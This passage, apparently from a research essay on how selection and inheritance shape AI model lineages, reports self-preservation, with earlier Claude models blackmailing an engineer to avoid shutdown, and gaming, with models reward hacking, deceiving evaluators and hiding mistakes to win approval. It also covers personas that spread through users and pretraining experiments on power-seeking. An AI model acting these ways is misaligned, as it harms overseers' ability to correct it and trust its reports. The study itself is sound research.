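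They also showed that, when $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of this process give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The number of rounds determines how far the model can move from its starting point. But the developers don't have to measure anyone's preferences, because each one trains a model to imitate data that already reflects what people chose to keep.

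The proof assumes that all choosers share one fixed taste, that each model reproduces its training data perfectly from unlimited samples, and that the reward has a maximum that the first model's outputs at least approach. This kind of selection cannot introduce anything new. The process ends with only the first model's best-liked outputs, in their original proportions.

Mixing in real data limits the change. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than in the real data. They also proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the chosen outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training set. Here $K$ is the number of outputs in each menu, so the limit for a menu of four pictures is a quarter.

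In their experiments the chooser was an image classifier instead of a person. Each round, an image generator produced 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, and the classifier's scores determined which 2,500 to keep. When the scores favoured aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever the label was. The mix of categories still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. Selection can therefore also spread traits that only accompany the ones being selected for. When the training data included enough real pictures, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose.

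Later work has relaxed the assumptions, with less clear-cut results. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people's tastes shift towards what they have been shown. If models train only on chosen outputs, whichever output has an early advantage eventually dominates, so small initial differences decide the outcome. With enough reference data, the system settles in the same state wherever it starts. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers several models that train on one another's outputs. Using more human-chosen data for one of them can then improve, weaken or even reverse its fit to human preferences. The people choosing outputs may also be malicious, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect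 a model from them.

The criteria for selecting outputs also affect how much variety and structure survive. Riis studied simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If all their output is published, the text loses its longer-range patterns, until a model that looks further ahead has no advantage. If text is selected for quality or correctness, as when programmers keep only code that passes its tests, some of those patterns survive. In a matched simulation of 40 generations, a measure of longer-range structure fell to nearly zero without this selection and settled at 2.57 bits with it. Even good filters remove failed attempts from which later models could learn to find and fix mistakes.

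### Text about AI systems

Pretraining data also contain descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction to safety research. A base model asked to act as an AI assistant might draw on these descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varying only the text about AI.

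The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after filtering out documents that mentioned AI systems or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained other models on ordinary text plus model-written documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation and behaved either well or badly. For further versions, they added these documents only in a short extra stage at the end.

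The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. The worse action usually helped the AI gain power, deceive someone or avoid being shut down. They tested each model before and after the same assistant training, which used example conversations and then pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows how often the models chose the worse action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After assistant training |
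|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Adding good examples throughout lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 percentage points, and about 60% of that difference remained after assistant training. For bad examples added at the end, a little over a third of the difference remained. The same models wrote both sets of documents, so the difference between good and bad examples must come from content, not writing style.

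The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to the loop on the public web, because nobody planted the text that the filter removed. Ordinary discussion of AI raised the base model's rate by about 14 points, but the difference fell to about 4 points after assistant training. The model trained throughout on extra bad examples ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model's familiarity with misconduct may make the misconduct easier to train away.

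These scores come from multiple-choice questions about the same scenarios on which the researchers had based the added documents. On questions from a textbook they had held back, good examples helped just as much, but bad examples added throughout made no difference. Each version was also trained only once, because pretraining is expensive.

The effect was much weaker in a more realistic test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment that added 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents to the training of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers then trained the model to reason about maths and code, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the version trained on good examples still did better than the version trained on bad ones, but by a smaller margin.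 In conversations and on tasks where the model acted on its own, the two versions behaved mostly alike, and sometimes the version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs behaved better.

Anthropic has had better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude base model on model-written documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an engineer. Similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring resistance to replacement, because earlier Claude models had sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

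Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs. In support, they found that Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name. They also succeeded with just 14 million tokens of fiction, but in Tice and colleagues' experiments, hundreds of millions of tokens of stories about good AIs had much less effect than the documents that discussed specific dilemmas. The two teams used different models, stories and tests, so it is hard to say which difference explains the contrasting results.

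Documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In 2025 Anthropic trained models on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score). The models then reward hacked more or less often, depending on what the documents described, and the change often survived further training. In 2026 Anthropic trained a model on documents about its intended behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples. The documents improved the results at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000.

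Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that conflicting examples can quickly undo such effects. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about an invented charter for assigning ships' crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When the fairest and cheapest crews later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation as before.

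The results are easier to reconcile if text about AI mainly shapes behaviour that later training does not determine. Anthropic's model had little training for situations like the blackmail scenario, so its expectations from pretraining affected what it did. Baines and colleagues' examples dealt directly with the choice being tested and overrode the documents. Text about AI would therefore also be able to shape persistence-promoting traits that no developer tests for, but the evidence so far covers only a few kinds of behaviour.

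### How strong is this channel?

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

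Programs that detect AI text make many mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues measured the error rates and corrected for them. Some error may remain, since their corrected estimates for 2019 are already between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on the type of site. The figure also counts pages rather than words, and a human-written page that AI has edited counts in full.

The share of AI text in training data could be higher or lower. AI text appears on 11.6% of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked, so a developer who favours prominent sites will collect less of it. Developers also add synthetic text of their own. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models generated over 98% of the data used to train assistants. When a company uses its previous model to write that data, it is distilling that model directly, and the model's influence on its successor is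 much more concentrated than any influence that arrives through the web.

Public text is probably the weakest of the three channels for most traits. Fine-tuning and distillation each draw on one or a few models, whereas Heron's published text is mixed with everyone else's. If Heron wrote a tenth of all AI text and a training set matched the crawl, its writing would appear on about 2.4% of pages. Many of those pages would be recipes or product descriptions, which show little of how Heron treats its users. The text is also unlikely to pass on much through subliminal learning, which is usually weak between unrelated models.

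A small amount of text can still matter if it concentrates on one subject. Tice and colleagues' documents made up only 1% of the training data. Gilestro also cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to implant a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

Public text also spreads traits regardless of descent. Any company that trains on the crawl can pick up Heron's habits, so Plover's descendants may acquire them as readily as Heron's own. This would make a habit more common everywhere without making Heron's descendants differ from Plover's, so it acts as a transmission bias and adds little to heritability. But if Heron's developer trains each new version on Heron's private conversations with users, rivals never see that text, and the habits that users rewarded can build up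 in a single lineage.

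## What is being copied: weights, a named model, a persona or a pattern of text?

Suppose Heron's developer retires Heron-Chat, keeps the weights on a backup drive, and gives the name to a new model. Plover, which was trained on Heron-Chat's answers, still writes in the same style, and a fan has published a prompt that makes another company's model talk like Heron-Chat. Whether Heron-Chat has survived depends on whether the name refers to the weights, the product, the writing style, or the persona (the character a model plays in conversation). A trait that helps one of these survive may have no effect on the others or may harm them.

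### Replicators and interactors

Biologists had a similar difficulty with genes and organisms. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that genes are the units of selection because a gene can persist for many generations, while each animal is a unique mixture of genes that ends with its death. Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection can't act on a single gene, only on the whole animal that carries it. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) credits the philosopher David Hull with showing that the two sides had different roles in mind.

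Hull's replicator is an entity that "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". His interactor is an entity that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others. When soot darkened English woodland and dark moths survived better than pale ones, the moths were the interactors and their genes the replicators. Dawkins similarly distinguished the replicator, "anything of which copies are made", from the vehicle, the body that carries replicators and helps them multiply. But he treated vehicles as subordinate, while Hull gave both roles equal importance.

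A file of weights is a good replicator because copying it preserves every number. Users, however, deal with a running system that combines the weights with a system prompt, filters and perhaps a search tool. This system is the interactor, because its behaviour leads people to keep, copy or drop the weights. The same weights can therefore succeed in one product and fail in another.

Dawkins's definition of a replicator can include too much. A child's thumbs resemble its parents' thumbs and exist partly because of them, so thumbs count as replicators if "copies" is read loosely. Heron's habit of opening with a compliment is a similar case, because it recurs in derivatives although nobody copies it on its own. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) offers a plainer test, in effect whether the entities meet Lewontin's three conditions, and applies it to genes, groups, artifacts and ideas. Using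 it requires knowing roughly where one entity ends and another begins, and which came from which.

### Stored weights, running copies and product names

Weights on a backup drive keep their structure perfectly, but like seeds in a seed bank, they have no interactor, meaning nothing that acts in an environment and so affects how often they are copied. Their fitness stays at zero unless somebody runs them, fine-tunes them or trains a student model on their outputs. A promise never to delete old weights would therefore preserve a model without giving its traits any further influence.

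The developer of a popular model may run the same weights on thousands of machines, and the copies could be counted as thousands of offspring or as one very large model. Botanists face the same question with quaking aspens, because what look like hundreds of trees may be shoots from a single root system. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions that grow from genetically identical seeds are scattered parts of one individual. Godfrey-Smith rejects this as a general rule because it would mean that bacteria that divide without mutating never reproduce, even though a strain that tolerates a toxin outcompetes one that doesn't.

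By his reasoning, running copies can count as offspring, but they determine which behaviours users meet today, not what later models are like. That depends on derivatives and students, so a closed model could answer a billion questions a day without leaving a successor.

Product names are poorer candidates for what is being copied. Dan Hendrycks, as Boudry and Friederich set out his argument, treats them as the units, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as variants and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as a line of descent. But passing a name from one version to the next is more like metamorphosis than reproduction. A caterpillar can turn into only one butterfly, and Godfrey-Smith points out that if nothing in a population multiplies, its members can differ in fitness only while the population shrinks.

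Suppose ten companies each sell one assistant, five assistants flatter their users, and every new version keeps its predecessor's habit. The share of flatterers stays at 50% until a company closes. If three of the companies without a flatterer close, the share rises to five in seven, or 71%, but only a few such rounds can happen before no companies are left. Product names can evolve faster if they branch, as when a company turns Heron into Heron Mini and Heron Pro.

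In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey describes current language models as having "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, so changes accumulate although the models don't reproduce. This description fits a chatbot with one current version but not open-weight models such as Qwen, which have many derivatives.

A new version released under the same name may not inherit the old weights if its base model was trained separately. In that case, the company passes on its code, data, training methods and preferences about how the model should answer.

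### Students, viruses and apple trees

Biological parents usually contribute some matter to their offspring, and the philosopher James Griesemer makes this a requirement for reproduction. The requirement would exclude every AI model, because copying a file moves no part of one disk onto another. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, rejects it because retroviruses such as HIV evolve without meeting it. An infected cell builds new virus particles from its own materials, and the parent virus supplies only the genetic sequence. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* similarly argues that synthetic genomes belong to the lineage of the natural genomes on which scientists modelled them.

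Distilled students are harder to classify. They resemble proteins converted by prions, misfolded proteins that make others of the same kind fold the same way. A prion passes on only its shape, to a protein that already existed, and Godfrey-Smith considers this a very dubious case of reproduction. If Plover was already a working model when its developer trained it on Heron-Chat's answers, distillation reshaped it in a similar way. If those answers made up most of Plover's training from the beginning, it would be more natural to call Plover an offspring. In both cases, Plover can keep some of Heron-Chat's manner even if Heron-Chat's weights are deleted.

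All of these ways of copying a model depend on machinery outside it. Godfrey-Smith calls bacteria simple reproducers, because they contain the machinery for making more bacteria. Animals are collective reproducers, built from cells, which are simple reproducers. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, which multiply only with the help of external machinery. Lewontin also stressed that genes don't copy themselves. AI models are scaffolded reproducers too, since engineers, software and data centres copy them. Their dependence on people is therefore no reason to think that they can't evolve.

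Apple trees may be a better comparison than viruses. People copy a model because they expect to gain from it, and they can stop, whereas a virus causes a cell to copy it whether or not this is good for the cell. Growers likewise chose to propagate Red Delicious apples, and every Red Delicious tree comes from one tree in Iowa by way of cuttings. A model that could rent servers and install its own weights would be more like a simple reproducer, though it would still need hardware that others had built.

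### Personas and the text that recreates them

A prompt can carry a persona between models that share no weights. In 2025 some chatbot users began spreading texts they called seeds and spores, which led models to adopt mystical personas that often talked about spirals. *Persona Parasitology* (Douglas 2026) argues that the replicator is the pattern of information and that the persona is only a symptom of it. In Hull's terms, the persona is the interactor.

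Text produces a persona, which then writes more text for its user to post. Ferns alternate between two forms in a similar way. The familiar leafy plant produces a small flat one, which produces another leafy plant. Reproduction can therefore work even when offspring look nothing like their immediate parents.

Separating the persona from the text matters because a persona's apparent intentions may be a poor guide to the text's effects. A persona might sincerely express a wish for peaceful coexistence while the text spreads by taking over much of its users' time. Personas that appear to suffer could also become more common simply because their distress moves people to repost them.

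Drawing on the study of parasites, Douglas also predicts that personas that push people to post online will become more harmful than private companions. A persona that relies on a long private relationship does best if its user stays healthy enough to keep talking, while one that spreads by getting text into the training data of later models depends on the user only until the text is online.

The evidence that any of this is happening is thin. Douglas proposed that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. In replies to *Persona Parasitology*, a Reddit moderator estimated that posts of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, and a reader who had tracked the original cases found only about half still active. Another commenter attributed the decline to the retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and concluded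 that the behaviour had come from that model's weights instead of from text that could move between models. But the decline could also have happened if the text did move between models, since a virus becomes rarer when its most susceptible hosts disappear, though it suggests that the text depended on a particular kind of model.

Text may become a more important unit of copying as people use more AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax notes that a small set of text files defines an agent such as OpenClaw, which relies on a language model for its thinking. Those files are much easier to copy than a leading model's weights, although they depend even more on outside systems.

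### Could people and AI become one reproducing unit?

Separate units can also merge into a larger one. Chromosomes formed from genes, animals from single cells, and insect colonies from insects. Each time, units that had reproduced separately became parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call this a transition in individuality. The parts then lose much of their ability to evolve on their own. A cell in the human body still divides and mutates, but unless it gives rise to eggs or sperm, its descendants normally die with the body.

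It is hard to explain how a group starts to evolve as a unit before it can reproduce as one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that its environment can at first impose reproduction and inheritance on it. He calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria.

The experimenters filled 60 wells with equal mixtures of red and green bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent marker. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and started two new ones from each of the other 30. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both colours survived, because selection among communities had overcome selection among cells. Rainey expects that such communities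 would eventually evolve ways to maintain an even mixture without the experimenters' help. Theoretical models support this prediction, but the experiment didn't test it.

Rainey thinks people could form units with AI in a similar way, under two conditions. The interactions between a person and an AI must affect the person's survival or number of children, and each child must receive an AI copied from the one its parents used. A law requiring parents to pass on the contents of their devices would meet the second condition. Human-AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, and selection among them would favour growing dependence until the law was no longer needed. To the objection that a hammer can also affect its owner's fortunes and that its design passes down the generations, Rainey replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two could adapt to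 each other much faster.

The second condition is the hardest to meet because human generations last decades, while a company may replace a model within a year. If the child's device downloads the newest model, what the parents' AI learned will survive only as stored settings and memories. Many people also use the same few models, which limits how much the AI half of each pair can vary.

Rainey later described a version that could work much faster, with businesses instead of families. Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system elsewhere and recruit new staff, creating a second firm much like the first. Competition would favour the combinations of system and staff that reproduced most reliably, and employees might keep their jobs only as long as they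 followed the system. One obstacle is that firms try to prevent close copies of themselves because the copies would be competitors, a point that a reply to *Persona Parasitology* makes about companies in general. Franchises are an exception.

Rainey warns that building the AI would not necessarily give people control of such a unit. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that merged with another microbe and then lost most of their genes. He thinks humans could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate.

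### Systems with no lasting self

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that an AI system is usually a single entity that persists. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task, with no lasting entity among them. Developers select weights, designs, training methods and data for how well they do a job, not for whether an individual system survives. People can copy a model that has been switched off for a year, while an animal had to stay alive long enough to pass on its traits. Drexler concludes that AI systems don't develop survival drives by default.

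In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry uses this argument against the idea that language models deceive people for their own benefit. Genes have "interests" in a loose sense, because their effects change how common they become. He claims that a deployed model has no such interests, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether its deception succeeds.

The best reply is that selection needs something that lasts through many brief lives and affects how often it is copied, but that need not be a lasting self. Dawkins focused on genes because organisms are short-lived. A task may take ten seconds, but the same weights, prompts and training recipe serve the next million tasks, and people are more likely to keep using them if those tasks go well.

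Boudry's claim about deployed models also seems too strong. Users' choices and ratings can influence which models a company keeps developing, which answers it trains on and which open-weight models other developers start from. If a model wins approval by hiding its mistakes, its successors can inherit that tendency, even though the model gains nothing.

Drexler's argument weakens the step from selection to an AI that wants to survive. He accepts that AI systems are under selection, and expects it to favour pleasing people, sometimes with catastrophic consequences. He also accepts that particular designs could produce systems with their own goals. A reader replying to Boudry expects agents with fairly stable identities and goals to arrive soon, because agents can complete longer and longer tasks.

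Selection also acts on a different unit when a system is made of many models. If a product sends each request to whichever of 20 models suits it best, users can't easily become attached to one set of weights, and the company can replace a model without anyone noticing. The product's survival will then depend more on its overall design and persona than on the character of any one model.

### Which units fit Lewontin's conditions best?

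The weights of open models are the best candidate for what is being copied. They vary, people make thousands of derivatives from them, and the parent is often identifiable. Fine-tuning, merging and quantization supply plenty of variation between one exact copy and the next. This answers one reply to *Persona Parasitology*, which objects that copying weights introduces no errors and so would leave selection without variation to act on. The main uncertainty is whether differences in a particular behaviour are heritable.

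Prompts and agent files come next. People can copy and edit them within minutes, but their effects depend so heavily on the model that a persona may not carry over to another one. Training recipes spread too, but companies borrow them in pieces, so it is hard to tell which recipe descends from which. Product names are few and mostly pass to a single successor. Pairs of people and AIs have no reliable form of inheritance yet.

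Several of these units can evolve at once. Godfrey-Smith argues that there is no fact about which one a trait is really for, beyond which entities the trait helped to survive and multiply. A trait can help one unit and hurt another. If Heron-Chat's manner is easy to imitate, it will spread to rival models that take Heron's customers. A persona that gets its users to post obsessively will spread its prompt, but may also lead developers to train the persona out of their models.

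A trait can become more common within every company while becoming rarer overall. Suppose two companies each run 100 assistants. At the first company, 80 of them make users reluctant to switch to a newer version, and at the second, 20 do. Those assistants stay in service longer, so their share rises to 90% at the first company and 30% at the second. But the cost of maintaining old versions drives away customers, and the first company shrinks to 50 assistants while the second grows to 200. The trait is now present in 45 + 60 = 105 of 250 assistants, or 42%, down from 50%.

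## When does selection among models change their traits?

In the last example, a trait became more common among each company's assistants but rarer overall, because the company where it was less common grew. In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates opposing causes like these. It applies to anything that has parents and offspring, including models.

### Selection and transmission

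Suppose parent model $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population and has trait value $z_i$, such as the fraction of test conversations in which it flatters the user. Its relative fitness $w_i$ is the number of derivatives it leaves divided by the average number. Its derivatives then make up a share $q_i w_i$ of the next generation. If their average trait value is $z_i + \Delta z_i$, the population's mean changes by

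$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \Big[\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \bar z\Big] + \sum_i q_i w_i\,\Delta z_i$$

Relative fitness averages 1, so the bracket is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when models with more of the trait leave more derivatives. The remaining sum is the average change between parents and offspring, with each parent counted in proportion to its derivatives:

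$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term.

Suppose three equally common models have flattery scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and leave 10, 20 and 30 derivatives. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the covariance is

$$\frac{(-0.5)(-0.3) + (0)(0) + (0.5)(0.3)}{3} = 0.10$$

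If every derivative matches its parent, the mean flattery score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If fine-tuning lowers every derivative's score to 0.15 below its parent's, the transmission term is −0.15 and the mean falls to 0.45, so flattery becomes rarer even though the more flattering models had more derivatives.

The transmission term also depends on which model's derivatives change. If fine-tuners lower the score by 0.2 only among derivatives of the most popular model, the term is −0.10 and exactly cancels selection. If they lower it by the same amount only among derivatives of the least popular model, the term is −0.03.

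The same calculation applies to the example of the two companies, with the companies as parents. Both started with 100 assistants, and the trait's share was 80% at one and 20% at the other. The first company shrank to 50 assistants and the second grew to 200, so their relative fitnesses were 0.4 and 1.6, and the selection term is −0.18. The share rose by 0.10 within each company, so the transmission term is +0.10. The two terms add up to −0.08, which is the overall fall from 50% to 42%. The rise within each company itself resulted from selection among assistants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains that one can account for such selection by applying the equation again inside the transmission term, and that modern work on selection among groups grew out of this step.

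The selection term also equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a line that predicts fitness from the trait. In the three-model example, the variance is 0.06 and the slope is about 1.67. If all the models flattered equally, the variance would be zero and selection could not change flattery, however much developers liked it.

Heritability, the slope $b$ of derivatives' scores on their parents', determines how much of the selection reaches the next generation. If whatever else affects the derivatives is unrelated to the parents' fitness, the equation becomes

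$$\Delta\bar z = b\,\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \overline{\Delta z}$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change from parent to offspring when popular parents get no extra weight. With a slope of 0.4, selection worth 0.10 raises the next generation's mean by only 0.04. With a slope of zero, it has no effect at all.

The accounting needs two adjustments for AI family trees. First, a merged model has several parents, and Frank allows each to be credited with a fraction of it. A distilled student can be treated similarly, though somebody has to decide how to divide the credit between its teacher and the model that supplied its weights. Second, new base models have no parents in the population, and *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* notes that such newcomers require an extra term. If 20 new base models averaging 0.25 join the 60 derivatives averaging 0.45, the overall mean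 drops to 0.40. A company that releases an unusually blunt base model can therefore lower the average without affecting existing lineages.

### Why a trend is weak evidence of selection

A steady increase in a trait can come from biased copying as well as from selection. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes. In a third, selection favored complexity because singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified what they heard enough to outweigh that selection. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs looked almost identical.

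Nettle argues that biologists can usually infer selection from a steady trend because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA does. But people who pass on songs change them in consistent directions, and the one-directional changes in licences and tasks on Hugging Face suggest that people who fine-tune models do too. So if assistants become more flattering over the next five years, we won't be able to tell from the trend alone whether developers copied the flattering ones more or trained all of them to flatter.

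Transmission and selection can also balance each other. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, observes that selection often improves a trait while transmission degrades it. Suppose selection adds 0.10 to the flattery score in each generation, and fine-tuners then remove a quarter of the total. Whether it starts at zero or 0.50, the score settles at 0.30, because 0.75 × (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.30. Flattery would persist even though every fine-tuner reduced it, as long as the models kept varying enough for selection to keep adding the same amount.

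Some biologists regard Price's equation as empty. Nowak and Highfield call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank, who believes he was the first to call it a tautology, replies that rearranging a quantity can reveal something useful about it. Gardner responds to the football comparison that a child learning the game needs to know that the aim is to score more goals.

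Both sides agree that the equation cannot predict what happens over many generations. It needs data on how many offspring each model left, and the covariance can change from one generation to the next. Dalla Riva's proof that model populations meet the Darwinian conditions has the same problem, since it applies only while the tasks people use models for stay roughly the same. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading source of new derivatives changed from Mistral to Meta to Qwen, so the reasons for choosing a parent may not stay the same for long.

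The covariance also doesn't show that flattery caused the success. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes work that interprets the equation causally, in terms of how the outcome would differ if somebody changed one factor and left the others alone. For models, that would mean releasing two versions that differ only in flattery and counting the derivatives of each.

### When AI systems design their successors

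Harris asks what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors. In biology, a population that copies itself perfectly becomes fitter over time. This follows from Price's equation if the trait is fitness itself. With $f$ as fitness before dividing by the average, the mean changes by

$$\Delta\langle f\rangle = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\langle f\rangle} \ge 0$$

Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem, and the average appeal of curated model outputs grows by the same formula.

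Imperfect copying can reverse the result. Harris imagines fitness as a hill with its peak at the best design, while mutations scatter offspring around their parents. If two traits vary, the long-run growth rate of the population on the hill is

$$\lambda = \frac{2h}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu(\nu+4)}}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the peak, and $\nu$ is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the hill. A narrow hill with a peak of 10 and $\nu = 0.5$ supports a growth rate of 5. A broader hill with a peak of 8 and $\nu = 0.05$ supports 6.4, so the population on it outcompetes the other. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Similarly, a base model that still performs well after careless fine-tuning might outlast a better one that is more easily damaged.

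Because an advanced AI could redesign its successor completely, Harris replaces the hill with an endlessly branching tree of possible programs, in which no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. Program $m$ proposes program $n$ as its successor with probability $Q_{nm}$, and people give $m$'s descendants an amount of computing power $f_m$, which is its fitness. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

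$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

People control $f$ but not $Q$. They decide which programs get computing power, while the programs determine what the successors are like.

Fitness need not rise in this model. If the first program can design only a slightly worse one, and that one can design only a worse one still, fitness may fall to zero because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris concedes that it seems odd for a capable AI to design worse successors, but notes that a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a better design.

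Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the total size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, starting from one unit of $n$. The exponent is its average growth factor per generation over the long run:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Suppose Heron has a fitness of 3 and its descendants each have a fitness of 1, while Plover has a fitness of 1 and its descendants each have a fitness of 2. After one generation, Heron's lineage is three times as large as Plover's. After three generations, Plover's lineage has grown to 4 and Heron's is still 3. Plover's lineage keeps doubling every generation while Heron's stays the same size, so Heron's share eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

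A program's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because the program's descendants are also the parent's descendants. Harris proves that if a branch's exponent is lower than the original program's, the branch's share of the population eventually vanishes, provided that the limits exist. They may not exist if, for example, fitness alternates between high and low for longer and longer periods.

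Some builders of self-improving agents have found the same difference between a program's own performance and that of its descendants. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent and lets agents modify their own code. The system tests new versions on programming benchmarks and builds an archive from which it picks later parents. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores each agent by the performance of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) attributes this choice to a poor match between an agent's own benchmark score and its potential to produce better agents. The descendant-based score is the closest thing to a measured lineage exponent, but it is a test success rate over a limited search rather than a growth rate over endless generations.

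### The locking condition

Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability $\eta$ of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy is as fit as the original and produces only copies of itself. The lineage can then keep a good design even if all of its redesigned successors are worse.

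The proof compares growth rates. Let $f^*$ be the upper limit of reachable fitness, and let $a$ be a threshold just below $f^*$ but above $(1-\eta)f^*$. The population then has two parts, locked copies with fitness above $a$ and everything else.

The population outside the group of fit locked copies can grow by at most a factor of $a$ per generation. Programs with a fitness of $a$ or less can't grow faster than that. Fitter programs that aren't locked can produce more offspring, but at least a fraction $\eta$ of those offspring join the fit locked group, so the number that remain outside it grows by a factor of at most $(1-\eta)f^*$, which is below $a$.

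At least one locked line in the group has a fitness above $a$ and keeps growing at that rate forever. The locked group therefore outgrows everything else, and its share approaches 100%. The average fitness ends up at or above $a$, and since $a$ can be arbitrarily close to $f^*$, the average converges to $f^*$.

Suppose $f^*$ is 2, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the threshold, which must then be above 1.8, is 1.9. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 gains on the rest by a factor of at least 1.95/1.9 per generation, which compounds to about 13 after 100 generations and 2,400 after 300. Convergence can be slow, and the theorem sets no limit on how long it takes.

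Locking demands more than storing old weights and running them again, which developers can already do. It requires a minimum share of every program's offspring to be frozen versions that never lead to anything new. Under locking, almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies, so almost all innovation stops. Harris also considers a weaker condition, in which every program has at least a probability $\eta$ of producing a successor no worse than itself. The long-run geometric average of fitness then stays above $\eta f^*$, but fitness in individual generations may keep rising and falling.

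Without the upper limit, a new program can be so successful that its offspring swamp all the older locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless. The average fitness can then keep rising while a large part of the population has a fitness of zero.

### If deceiving evaluators pays

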